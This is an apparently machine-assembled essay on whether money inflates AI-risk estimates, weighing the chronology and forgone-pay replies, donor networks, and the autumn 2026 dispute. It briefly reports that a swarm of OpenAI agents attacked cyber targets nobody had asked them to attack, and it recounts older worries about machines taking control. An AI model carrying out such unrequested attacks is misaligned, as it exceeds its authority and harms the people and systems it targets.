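# Did concern about AI risk come before the money? The arguments from chronology and forgone pay

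## The accusation and the two replies to it

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence think it could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Their critics think they overestimate the danger, and that money is a large part of the reason, since some of the people giving the warnings get salaries, grants, investment or standing from them. The two common replies are that the worry came before the money, and that many of the people who worry could earn more by helping to make AI more powerful but choose not to.

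"AI catastrophe" here means a catastrophe for the whole human species. Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in 2024 and asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Alexander, 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). People who warn about AI often have a wider range of harms in mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) names loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Other company heads have given similar warnings, as have academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI.

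Many of the warnings also come from nonprofits that do safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems, as opposed to capabilities research, which aims to make the systems more able. Many of their staff and funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. Some members later came to think that preventing catastrophe was the most important thing they could fund, and they made AI their top priority.

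### Four versions of the charge

The incentive charge is that money, jobs or status tied to AI risk lead people to estimate that risk as higher than the evidence supports. It covers four different accusations, and critics often switch between them without noticing. The accusations need separate names because evidence against one may not count against the others.

The *lying version* is that people say things they do not believe in order to make money. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, came close to it in an essay of June 2023. He borrowed an old story from economics about Prohibition, in which Baptists backed the ban on alcohol because they thought drink did harm, and bootleggers backed it because they profited from illegal sales. He wrote that some of AI's apparent Baptists are really bootleggers, since there is now a whole profession of AI safety experts and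 "they are paid to be doomers". Andreessen also conceded that attacking people's motives is not enough, and went on to argue against the warnings themselves. Taken literally, the lying version requires a large number of people, including some who have left the field's best-paid employers, to keep up the same pretence for years.

In the *bias version*, people mean what they say, but their stake in a conclusion has tilted their judgement toward it, usually without their noticing. This is usually called motivated reasoning. It works mostly through uneven effort. People readily accept welcome findings but search unwelcome ones for flaws, and since most studies have flaws, they usually find some. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a somewhat similar argument about Amodei. He is willing to grant, at least for the sake of argument, that the concern is genuine, but he points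 out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His main worry is whether someone in that position should help to write the rules, and Amodei's sincerity hardly matters to that question.

In the *selection version*, the fault lies with the funders rather than the speakers. Suppose that a hundred researchers form honest estimates, most of them near 5% and a few near 50%, and that a funder who is already worried gives grants to the ten highest. No one has lied or even reasoned badly, but the funded field will sound far more alarmed than the hundred did. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of groups that work on AI risk and traces much of their money to a small circle of donors. The largest by far, on her account, is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy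 until November 2025), which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. She calls the result a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups are more fragmented than that, and that rich people agreeing about a risk is no argument against it. He is right on the second point, but the selection version is only meant to explain why the public hears so much from one side, not to show that the risk is unreal.

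Kevin Bass (2026) turned the selection version into a feedback loop in a post on X. Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into his foundation. By Bass's account, the foundation is the main source of money for a network that includes METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI. So when Anthropic prospers, the shares rise, the grants grow, and the warnings get louder whether or not the danger has grown. It is a serious point that funding could make warnings louder without stronger evidence. Bass also says METR is on Anthropic's payroll, but that does not follow from a shared investor.

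The last version of the accusation, the *company version*, concerns AI firms rather than researchers or charities. It holds that they talk up the danger to sell products or to win favourable regulation. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) sets out the reasoning that critics attribute to the firms, in which frightening claims excite investors and alarm the public. The alarm leads to regulation, and if the leading companies help draft it, compliance becomes too expensive for newcomers to compete. Economists call this regulatory capture. A simpler variant treats the warnings as advertising, on the theory that software powerful enough to end civilisation must also be capable of routine office work. Another variant, popular on the left, holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*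 begins with an oddity that invites all of these suspicions, which is that the industry's leaders call their product both inevitable and possibly lethal to everyone.

### What the replies answer on their face

The *chronology reply* is that incentives cannot explain beliefs held before large funding existed. Its defenders point to the years from roughly 2000 to 2014. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The group was warning about advanced AI when hardly anyone would pay for such warnings. Some of today's AI company heads also voiced this worry before they had companies, as Alexander emphasizes.

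This is a strong answer to the lying version, at least for the people it covers, because someone who gave a warning when it paid nothing probably did not invent it for pay. It also has some force against the company version, since a future executive could not have been promoting a firm that did not exist, though the firm may still have found the old warning useful later. It only partly answers the bias version, because a stake acquired later can still bias the judgements that follow. It does little against the selection version, which predicts early belief, since a worried funder in 2020 would look for someone who was already very worried in 2005.

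The *forgone-pay reply* is that many safety researchers could earn more elsewhere, so money cannot be why they believe what they do. It rests on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up when making a choice. If a capabilities team would pay a nonprofit researcher three times her salary, her worry about AI is costing her money, even if she is already paid well.

The argument from forgone pay also works best against the lying version, since few people would give up much income to keep up a pretence. It answers the bias version if the bias comes from pay, but not if it comes from status, friends or a sense of mission. Against the company version, its strength depends largely on who is speaking. An employee who leaves and gives up shares has little to gain from talking up the share price, whereas an executive who stays has made no such sacrifice. The argument can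 even support the selection version. If safety work does pay less, the people who take it will tend to be the most alarmed of those who could have, so the pay gap will itself select for high estimates of the risk.

### Origin, sincerity and the size of the estimate

Judging these replies depends mostly on two distinctions. One is between the *origin* of a belief, which is how a person or group first came to it, and its *maintenance*, which is what keeps them holding it as strongly as they do now. A woman might decide at twenty-five that cycling is the best way to get around her city, then open a bicycle shop at thirty-five. The shop cannot have caused her belief, but it gives her a new reason to look for mistakes when someone publishes a worrying study of cycling accidents. Someone deciding whether to trust her today would ask about the shop as well as about what she thought at twenty-five.

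The other distinction is between *sincerity*, whether a person really holds a belief, and *accuracy*, whether the belief is true or the estimate well judged. A man turns down $400,000 for his house because he is sure it is worth $500,000. Passing up such a large sum is good evidence that he means it. But a buyer can learn very little about the house from his refusal, because owners are often attached to their homes and may overvalue them.

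The incentive charge is also about degree. Critics can accept that the risk is above zero, and that some people would worry about AI without a grant, and still say that the evidence supports 5% while the people with a stake say 50%. Showing that someone was already worried in 2005 doesn't answer this unless it is also clear how worried she was. If she said 5% then and says 50% now, either the evidence or the money might have changed her estimate. Even if she has said 50% throughout, the evidence since 2005 might have called for a lower figure, and her stake might have kept her from lowering it. Published estimates leave plenty of room for this kind of disagreement, with those that Alexander quotes from prominent worriers ranging from 10% to about 80%.

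A small bias, repeated across many pieces of evidence, can turn a low estimate of the danger into a high one. Moving from a probability of 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 50% (odds of 1 to 1) takes evidence that is 19 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. No honest person would misread a single finding that badly. But if someone weighs ten separate pieces of evidence and treats each as favouring danger by a third more than it does, the errors multiply to a factor of about 18 (4/3 to the tenth power), and a well-judged 5% becomes about 48%. The same calculation applies in reverse to someone whose living depends on AI being safe.

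### The quarrel in autumn 2026

None of this was new in 2026. In November 2025, David Sacks, then the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, was already attacking what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex," and Roytburg reported his claim that donors' money had bought the American public's distrust of AI. The accusation reached a larger audience in September 2026.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that the company was gambling with people's lives. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) records that Coxon insisted in the same note that the alarm inside the companies was not a marketing stunt, but people suspected one almost at once. Parker Thayer, who researches political funding, saw the start of a well-financed publicity operation and noted that Moskovitz and another major funder of safety work, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn,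 were both investors in Anthropic. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, called it a "psy op", according to Ough.

Days later Amodei published his call for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets no one had asked them to attack. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for slowing down, as did Musk, despite his talk of a psy op. These events offer an alternative to the incentive charge as an explanation of why the warnings grew louder that month. There was new evidence to be alarmed about, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares, so timing alone cannot separate the two explanations.

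The administration took the critics' side. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". In a memo that circulated in the White House, a Trump political adviser accused effective altruists of having built an "AI-doom pipeline" and dwelt on the Amodei family's connections to the movement. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, tied organisations that warn about AI to backers close to Anthropic. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company was hostile too, telling Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit".

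For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an analysis for the publication Model Republic, Tyler Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash, and sort their posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a doomer cult, and another attacked METR. All nine had been around for a long time and spiked right after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Much of the output came from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry, or political groups working for them, including a16z, which also pays for some of the lobbying against regulation. Johnston concludes that the accusation applies equally to the accusers and their targets.

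His evidence supports a narrower claim than that of a single organised campaign. He searched for accounts that were promoting the backlash, so his sample can show which of them were loud and when, but not how typical they are of people who doubt the warnings. He also found active critics with no known tie to the industry, including a few on the left. A sudden spike would be expected after a thread with 173 million views, even without coordination. Johnston himself grants that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism. If a financial stake is a reason to discount what people say about AI risk, it applies to a venture capital firm as well as a grant-funded researcher. Discounting both doesn't change how well supported the researcher's 50% estimate is.

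## The case that incentives inflate AI risk estimates

The more careful critics ask for disclosure and do not accuse anyone of lying. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has spent years tracing the field's money, wants reporters covering predictions that AI will escape control to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it, and who pays for the work. She adds in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that reporters need not denounce every such claim, only tell readers which network it came from. That request is reasonable, since readers would want the same information about a drug trial.

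### Weiss-Blatt on how donors built the field

She argues more broadly that philanthropy created much of what the public hears about AI catastrophe. She holds three donors responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations: Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who later went to prison for fraud. In Techdirt's *2023*, she cites as an example an open letter from that year that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety organised the letter, and by her count over 90% of the center's money came from Coefficient Giving.

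Donors have also paid for some of the coverage of AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the Tarbell Center places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News and pays their salaries with money from donors close to effective altruism. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on AI, had funded 30 projects to produce AI safety content and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

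This is good evidence that grants increase the amount of public advocacy, since without them there would be fewer letters, fellowships and videos. It is weaker evidence about why people believe what they say. A grant to the Center for AI Safety helps to explain why the open letter existed and why it got prominent news coverage, but most of its signatories did not work for the center.

Weiss-Blatt comes closer to personal incentives in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, where she draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman. Gleiberman argues that when effective altruists give to a malaria charity, the money goes to poor people abroad, but much of what they give to AI safety goes to other effective altruists as salaries, grants and career support. So a member may get a job by persuading donors that AI matters most, but gains nothing personally by persuading them that malaria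 does.

But the same article gives reason to doubt that the money produced the belief. It mainly argues that the movement's leaders recruited people with talk of global poverty while privately caring more about AI and other threats to human survival, and it cites forum posts from as early as 2011. In a 2012 post, MacAskill wrote that such threats are far more important than poverty if one takes the arguments about them seriously. If the leaders were hiding this belief in 2012, they already held it, so Weiss-Blatt's evidence is consistent with a small group believing it first and rich donors amplifying it later.

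### What the funding totals count

The sums she reports have grown quickly. At the end of 2023 she put effective altruist funding of work on AI catastrophe at half a billion dollars since 2014, excluding money for nearer-term problems such as privacy and disinformation. A later summary gave a figure of $883 million. She then pointed out on X, in a post saved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, that neither figure included FLI's $665 million, which brought the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. In October 2026 she published a map of the field's funding that totaled about $2.9 billion.

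The map's $2.9 billion total combines what donors have given with what they have said they expect to give, so not all of it has been spent. Its largest projected item comes from a forecast by Coefficient Giving. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Some of these grants pay out over two or three years, so even committed money may not have been spent yet.

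FLI received more than half a billion dollars in a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021, but receiving a gift is not the same as spending it. If FLI passes some of the money on to another group, a total that includes both the gift and the grant counts the same dollars twice. Any count of donations also leaves out the safety teams inside AI companies, whose pay comes from investors and customers, and everything that opponents of AI regulation spend. These problems with counting don't mean the field is poor, since Coefficient's AI safety commitments alone will have grown about sixfold in two years if the 2026 forecast holds.

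Future donations may matter more to the incentive argument than past ones. Stripe's Nan Ransohoff has estimated that share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient as one of the two main vehicles expected to handle the resulting gifts. Most of that money may go to causes other than AI. But Coefficient is already telling its strongest grantees to plan for bigger budgets and higher salaries, partly so that the field will be ready for new donors. A researcher on modest pay today can therefore still have a stake in her organisation's future growth.

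### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Citing Weiss-Blatt's research, David Sacks claimed that donors had bought the American public's distrust of AI by paying for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. According to Roytburg, his evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

The poll cannot support that conclusion, because China and the United States also differ in their press, their politics and their recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people feel about a new technology. Matthew Adelstein made a better objection when he told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the donors pay to spread. If the donors' money had caused the public's distrust of AI, one would expect people to share the donors' fears.

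Sacks was also explaining why ordinary Americans are wary of AI, while the incentive charge is about why researchers give high estimates of the risk. Even if he was entirely right, that would not settle whether a researcher who puts the risk at 50% got there because of her salary, since an advertising campaign can spread a sound estimate as easily as an inflated one.

### Warnings that help the companies

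Critics on the left usually criticize the AI companies. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) accuses them of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026) promises to look behind a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic".

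AI companies are on different sides of the fight over regulation, which complicates the argument about it. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund with no limit on its election spending), started with more than $100 million from a16z, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, its purpose was to discourage politicians from regulating AI. If the leading firms were using talk of extinction to get themselves regulated, it would be strange for a founder of one of them to fund opposition to regulation. The accusation fits Anthropic better, and super PACs with backing from Meta and OpenAI say that the people they call doomers are promoting rules that will favour that company.

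Other critics allege a publicity strategy without denying that the fear is real. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) examines the career of Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September quarrel. Goertzel concludes that Coxon belonged to an organised movement before he joined either OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the movement helped him time and publicise his exit. He also says that Coxon's alarm seems heartfelt. By this account, Coxon's belief came before his job.

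### MIRI's income and the Mechanize essay

The most direct argument about a livelihood came up almost by accident, in a discussion on a forum for effective altruists. In November 2025 the three founders of Mechanize, a company whose long-term aim is to automate all valuable work in the economy, published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a critique of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They complain that the book rests on parables and analogies, and that Yudkowsky and Soares have treated every development in AI since they formed their views as compatible with those views. The critique compares this method to theology, because no observation of today's systems seems able to count against it. The critique does not mention anyone's pay.

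A reader replied that the critique was reasonable but hard to read in good faith, given that the Mechanize founders' business depends on AI advancing. Another commenter answered that this logic "cuts both ways", because MIRI pays both authors well, and if they announced that the risk of extinction was very low, the donations would probably stop and they would lose their jobs. The commenter thought the pressure on them might be greater than on the founders, because engineers who build AI can use the same skills to make it safe, while it is harder to see who else would employ someone whose expertise is in arguing that AI will kill everyone.

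Others in the thread disputed this. One thought that donors who shared Yudkowsky's general outlook would keep funding him if he lowered his estimate and moved to a subtler problem in AI safety, and that a more mainstream view might even bring in more money. That seems possible if he changed his mind slightly, but much less plausible if he changed it a lot, since few people would donate to prevent an extinction that MIRI itself had called very unlikely. The commenter who raised MIRI's income did so to show how easily people can make such accusations against anyone they disagree with, not to accuse anyone.

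The essay's complaint about method and the comment about income are stronger together, because a financial stake biases forecasts most where evidence rarely forces anyone to admit a mistake. A weather forecaster with a financial interest in rain would still have to explain a week of sunshine. Someone who forecasts a single event that has never happened doesn't face that kind of check. If their theory also allows every AI system before the dangerous one to be friendly, that friendly behaviour need not count against it. A person paid to forecast that the event will not happen also lacks such a check.

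### How a stake could raise an estimate

Suppose a researcher works for a nonprofit that exists to prevent AI catastrophe. If she came to think the risk was one in a thousand, she would have to tell her colleagues that their work hardly mattered and her funders that they should spend their money elsewhere. Even if nobody threatened her, her estimate could be pushed upward if she noticed, even dimly, that a low one would cause her much more trouble than a high one.

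This affects what she checks. Suppose there are ten alarming findings and ten reassuring ones about the danger, and five of each are seriously flawed. If she checks all twenty with equal care, she will keep five of each, but if she checks only the reassuring ones, she will keep ten alarming findings and five reassuring ones. The five she rejected were all flawed, so a colleague who reviewed those rejections would find no mistakes, even though her failure to check the alarming findings biased the result.

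In most fields, a researcher has rivals who would enjoy proving her wrong, so they examine her work. That protection weakens when her reviewers, friends and likely next employers all depend on the same conclusion, and it weakens further when there are few funders. Coefficient says that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The change was meant to save time and probably does, but it also means that two people's sense of what is plausible can decide whether a project exists.

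People who come to doubt the risk may lose their grants, or find the work pointless and leave. Either way, the average estimate among those who remain goes up, even though none of them has changed her mind. Funders can have the same effect by choosing newcomers who are already worried. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, mocks this with an imaginary drone policy that ignores aviation experts. It instead funds young graduates and hobbyists to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones at people, a danger they all already think is likely.

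This description fits a group like MIRI, which works on one subject, better than it fits Coefficient. About half of what Coefficient expects to give away in 2026 is going to global health charities, so the organisation could survive the discovery that AI is safe, though its AI staff might be worse off. Critics have also given too little evidence that dissenters lose their funding. The Mechanize founders all worked at Epoch AI, a research group that Coefficient funds, before leaving to start their company. Barnett says he was publicly doubting the arguments for AI risk from at least 2023. Coefficient has since recommended $68 million for Epoch over three years, more than double its support over the previous four.

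### What the charge predicts

People in the field may instead give high estimates because the arguments and evidence persuaded them. Much of what critics cite fits both explanations equally well. People who think AI is dangerous will tend to take jobs trying to reduce the danger, whether or not the jobs then affect their judgement. Warnings and budgets have grown together, but AI has become far more capable over the same years, which would have increased both.

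TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, joined more than a decade ago to work on global health and was at first sceptical of the organisation's interest in AI. He now thinks its early bets on AI have aged well. In a single case like this, an outsider can't tell whether the person learned from events or absorbed the views of the place where he made his career.

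The two accounts lead to different predictions in a few cases. If having a stake raises estimates, people in funded jobs should respond more to bad news about AI than to equally strong good news. Those who leave for work unconnected with AI should tend to lower their estimates afterwards, and people who know as much but have no stake should give lower estimates from the start. The last comparison is the easiest to make but the least useful, because worried people are more likely to take the funded jobs in the first place. Following the same people as they enter and leave those jobs would be much better. Weiss-Blatt and Sacks do neither, but trace the money and assume it affects belief.

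A fall in the value of AI companies would be another test of whether incentives inflate risk estimates. TNW points out that the next round of safety funding depends on shares in the companies that safety groups examine, so a crash would shrink the groups' budgets even if AI systems kept getting more powerful. The incentive charge would become much more plausible if warnings then grew quieter while the evidence of danger increased, and less plausible if they stayed as loud with fewer people paid to give them.

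That dependence on AI shares also creates an incentive in the other direction. A group that hopes for gifts of Anthropic shares might say frightening things about AI in general but be lenient towards Anthropic. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* raises this worry about SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. Its main funder is Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. The article concedes that SaferAI has issued three downgrades, which does not look like favouritism, but maintains that the arrangement is a conflict of interest regardless of the ratings. That is a fair reason to demand disclosure, but not a reason to think the ratings, or the field's estimates of catastrophe, are too high rather than too low.

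### The sceptics have stakes too

Many of the people who call the risk exaggerated would also lose money if they were wrong. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and rejects their warnings, has his own AI company. Sacks is a venture capitalist. emptywheel's *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!* (2025) discussed a New York Times profile in which even Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, called Sacks a prime example of ethical conflict. Sacks left his White House post in March 2026, but the Revolving Door Project notes that he went on to co-chair the president's science council, whose members include Marc Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg. One commenter in the forum thread guessed that Barnett, a Mechanize founder, would probably become a billionaire if the company succeeded.

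Comparing how much money each side has at stake is little help in judging AI risk, because the probability of a catastrophe is unlikely to depend on which side has more. Coefficient committed more to AI safety in 2025 than Leading the Future raised at its launch, but the investors behind the AI companies have vastly more at risk than either. By October 2026 the political money had shifted too. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future took in no new donations in its latest quarter, while super PACs that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign funds.

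When a bridge collapses and the case goes to court, the builder and the victims' families each hire an engineer. If the jury learns who is paying each one, it has good reason to check both sets of calculations carefully, but it still doesn't know why the bridge fell. The families' engineer also cannot defend his own figures by pointing out that the builder's engineer is paid. Averaging the two estimates will not help either, since if one side says 50% and the other says 0.1%, the midpoint depends on how extreme an estimate each side was willing to give.

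So the symmetry objection succeeds against anyone who says the warnings must be wrong because of who pays for them, since the same reasoning would make the reassurances wrong too. But it doesn't refute the original suspicion that incentives inflate the risk estimates.

Critics can reject the forecasts without questioning the forecasters' motives. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, thinks the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030 is absurd. But his article *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) begins by defending Coxon against people who were attacking his character and understating his experience. Marcus points out that Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in total, so he could speak about what people there believe, even if some of his predictions went beyond his expertise.

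Commenters made the same argument against Barnett, suggesting that Mechanize's prospects had shaped his opinions. He answered that he had formed his main views on AI risk before he was in a position to profit much from them, and that writing essays was not the most lucrative use of his time. The first answer is the chronology reply and the second is close to the forgone-pay reply, here given by someone whose company exists to speed AI up. Another commenter told him that these answers showed only that he was not lying. Motivated reasoning is largely self-deception, the commenter said, and people will give up a lot to maintain it.

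## The case from chronology: warnings that came before the funding

People who warn about AI can defend themselves by pointing to when they made their warnings, as Barnett did with his own views, and their written record goes back further than his. Some of them published warnings more than 20 years ago, when there were almost no paid jobs in the subject.

### The argument and its missing premise

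The chronology reply has four steps.

1. A cause must come before its effect.
2. Large funding for work on AI risk came only after about 2014.
3. Some people already believed before then that AI could cause a catastrophe.
4. So the funding did not cause those people to believe it.

The second step is easy to check. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, a dated list of events in the field, Coefficient Giving made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI in 2017. Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel had funded much of the earlier work with much smaller amounts.

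The first step has a small gap, because people can act on the hope of money before there is any. In October 2000 SIAI predicted on its website that its own AI would overtake human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, and added that the date depended heavily on funding. So in its first year SIAI was tying its forecasts to its need for donations. But anyone who could program and wanted a comfortable living in 2000 had much better options than working at a new nonprofit that hoped to build such an AI.

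The fourth step therefore looks sound. But it concerns what a few people believed in the past, while critics object to the estimates that a whole field gives now. The reply needs two more steps to address that objection.

5. Today's estimates are that same early belief, held by the same people, just as strongly and for the same reasons.
6. So the funding does not explain today's estimates either.

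People who give the chronology reply usually leave step 5 unstated, and that step can fail in several ways. One is that many of the people now warning about AI risk began after the funding did. By Alexander's account, Hinton and Bengio both turned to public warning in 2023, years after the large grants began. The reply doesn't cover them, so they would need some other defence, such as the fact that Hinton left a job at Google to speak. It also doesn't cover a researcher who first heard about AI risk in 2022 from the group that then hired her.

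A weaker version of step 5 might still help her. If unpaid people found the arguments persuasive in 2005, then people can be persuaded by them without being paid, and it is less surprising that she was persuaded too. How much this helps depends on what the unpaid people believed.

### Alexander on the company leaders

Alexander applies the reply to the heads of AI companies, a small group for whom step 5 is easier to defend. He is answering the company version of the charge, which he calls clearly false in all its variants. One of his reasons is that the leaders who now give the warnings gave "the exact same warnings before they had AI companies".

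Alexander's fullest example is Amodei, who was debating strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013, before working in tech. Alexander also cites a podcast from July 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI and its safety team consisted of him and Paul Christiano. Amodei feared a race in which companies would neglect safety, and he hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

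The 2017 evidence doesn't really support an argument from chronology, because OpenAI was already paying Amodei to work on safety and the $30 million grant came that year. But Hedley's story counts against the claim that talk of catastrophe at OpenAI in 2017 was a sales technique. If it had been, a president as interested in money as Brockman should have welcomed it, yet by Hedley's account he could not see how it would help the company beat its competitors. The story is much weaker evidence about Anthropic in 2026, when warnings might be better for business.

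Two of OpenAI's founders also warned about AI before OpenAI launched in December 2015. In October 2014, Elon Musk said that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman published this less than ten months before the launch, so a suspicious reader might wonder whether he was already building support for OpenAI.

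Altman's post would have been an odd advertisement. He thought other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He put AI first because of how much harm it could do, and gave little idea of how likely he thought that harm was.

Readers of early warnings need to distinguish three claims: that a catastrophe is possible, that it is likely, and that people should act urgently to prevent it. On most views, a 2% chance of human extinction would call for urgent action even though extinction would be unlikely. The charge that incentives bias people's views of AI risk is about the size of their estimates, so an early claim that a catastrophe is possible, or that preventing it is urgent, does little to answer it.

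### Turing, Wiener and Good

The oldest warnings usually cited are claims about what could happen. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for BBC radio, Turing asked his audience to assume "for the sake of argument" that thinking machines could exist. He reasoned that they would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, gave no probability and did not suggest doing anything about it.

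Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at MIT, was more specific about how things might go wrong. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) noted that checkers programs could already beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of training. He worried that a machine with the wrong purpose might act too fast for anyone to stop it. A man who programmed his bottle factory for maximum output might be bankrupt before he noticed the unsold bottles. A learning machine trained on war games might win a nuclear war on points even though the nation did not survive. But Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time.

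In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would set off an "intelligence explosion" as machines designed better machines. Good held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He was wrong about the date, and his probability was for the machine rather than for a disaster. He raised the danger only in a proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

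### Joy's warning from inside the industry

Bill Joy had more to lose than any of them. He was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, when he proposed in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that researchers give up certain kinds of work altogether. Markoff (2000) described him as breaking ranks with a usually optimistic industry. Joy said there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers", which seems right in his own case. Sun made its money from more powerful computers, and he was arguing that such computers might help to replace the human species.

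Joy was writing about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as much as about robots. He feared that people would come to depend on intelligent machines until they could no longer switch them off, or that robots would outcompete them for resources. He asked how to proceed if extinction was "a likely, or even possible, outcome", without saying which he thought it was. For figures, he cited the philosopher John Leslie, who had put the risk of human extinction from all causes at 30% or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Joy was much more definite about urgency, writing that the last chance to assert control was "rapidly approaching".

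His account of how his fears changed is better evidence than the date of his essay. He was worried about nanotechnology in 1989, but stopped worrying when physicists persuaded him that it might not work. The worry came back in 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular-scale electronics had become practical. Nobody was paying him to worry, and his fear fell and rose with the technical news, as it should have if he was judging the risk honestly. His forecast was still poor. He thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, tiny machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2020.

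### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the academic papers

Yudkowsky worked for an organisation that he had helped to found. In "Creating Friendly AI", published in June 2001, he described an AI whose main goal would be to become friendlier, and which would learn from experience what that meant. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), he expected the first self-improving AI to gain almost absolute physical power over the world. A mistake by its designers could therefore be catastrophic. At that point, however, Yudkowsky thought he could solve the problem.

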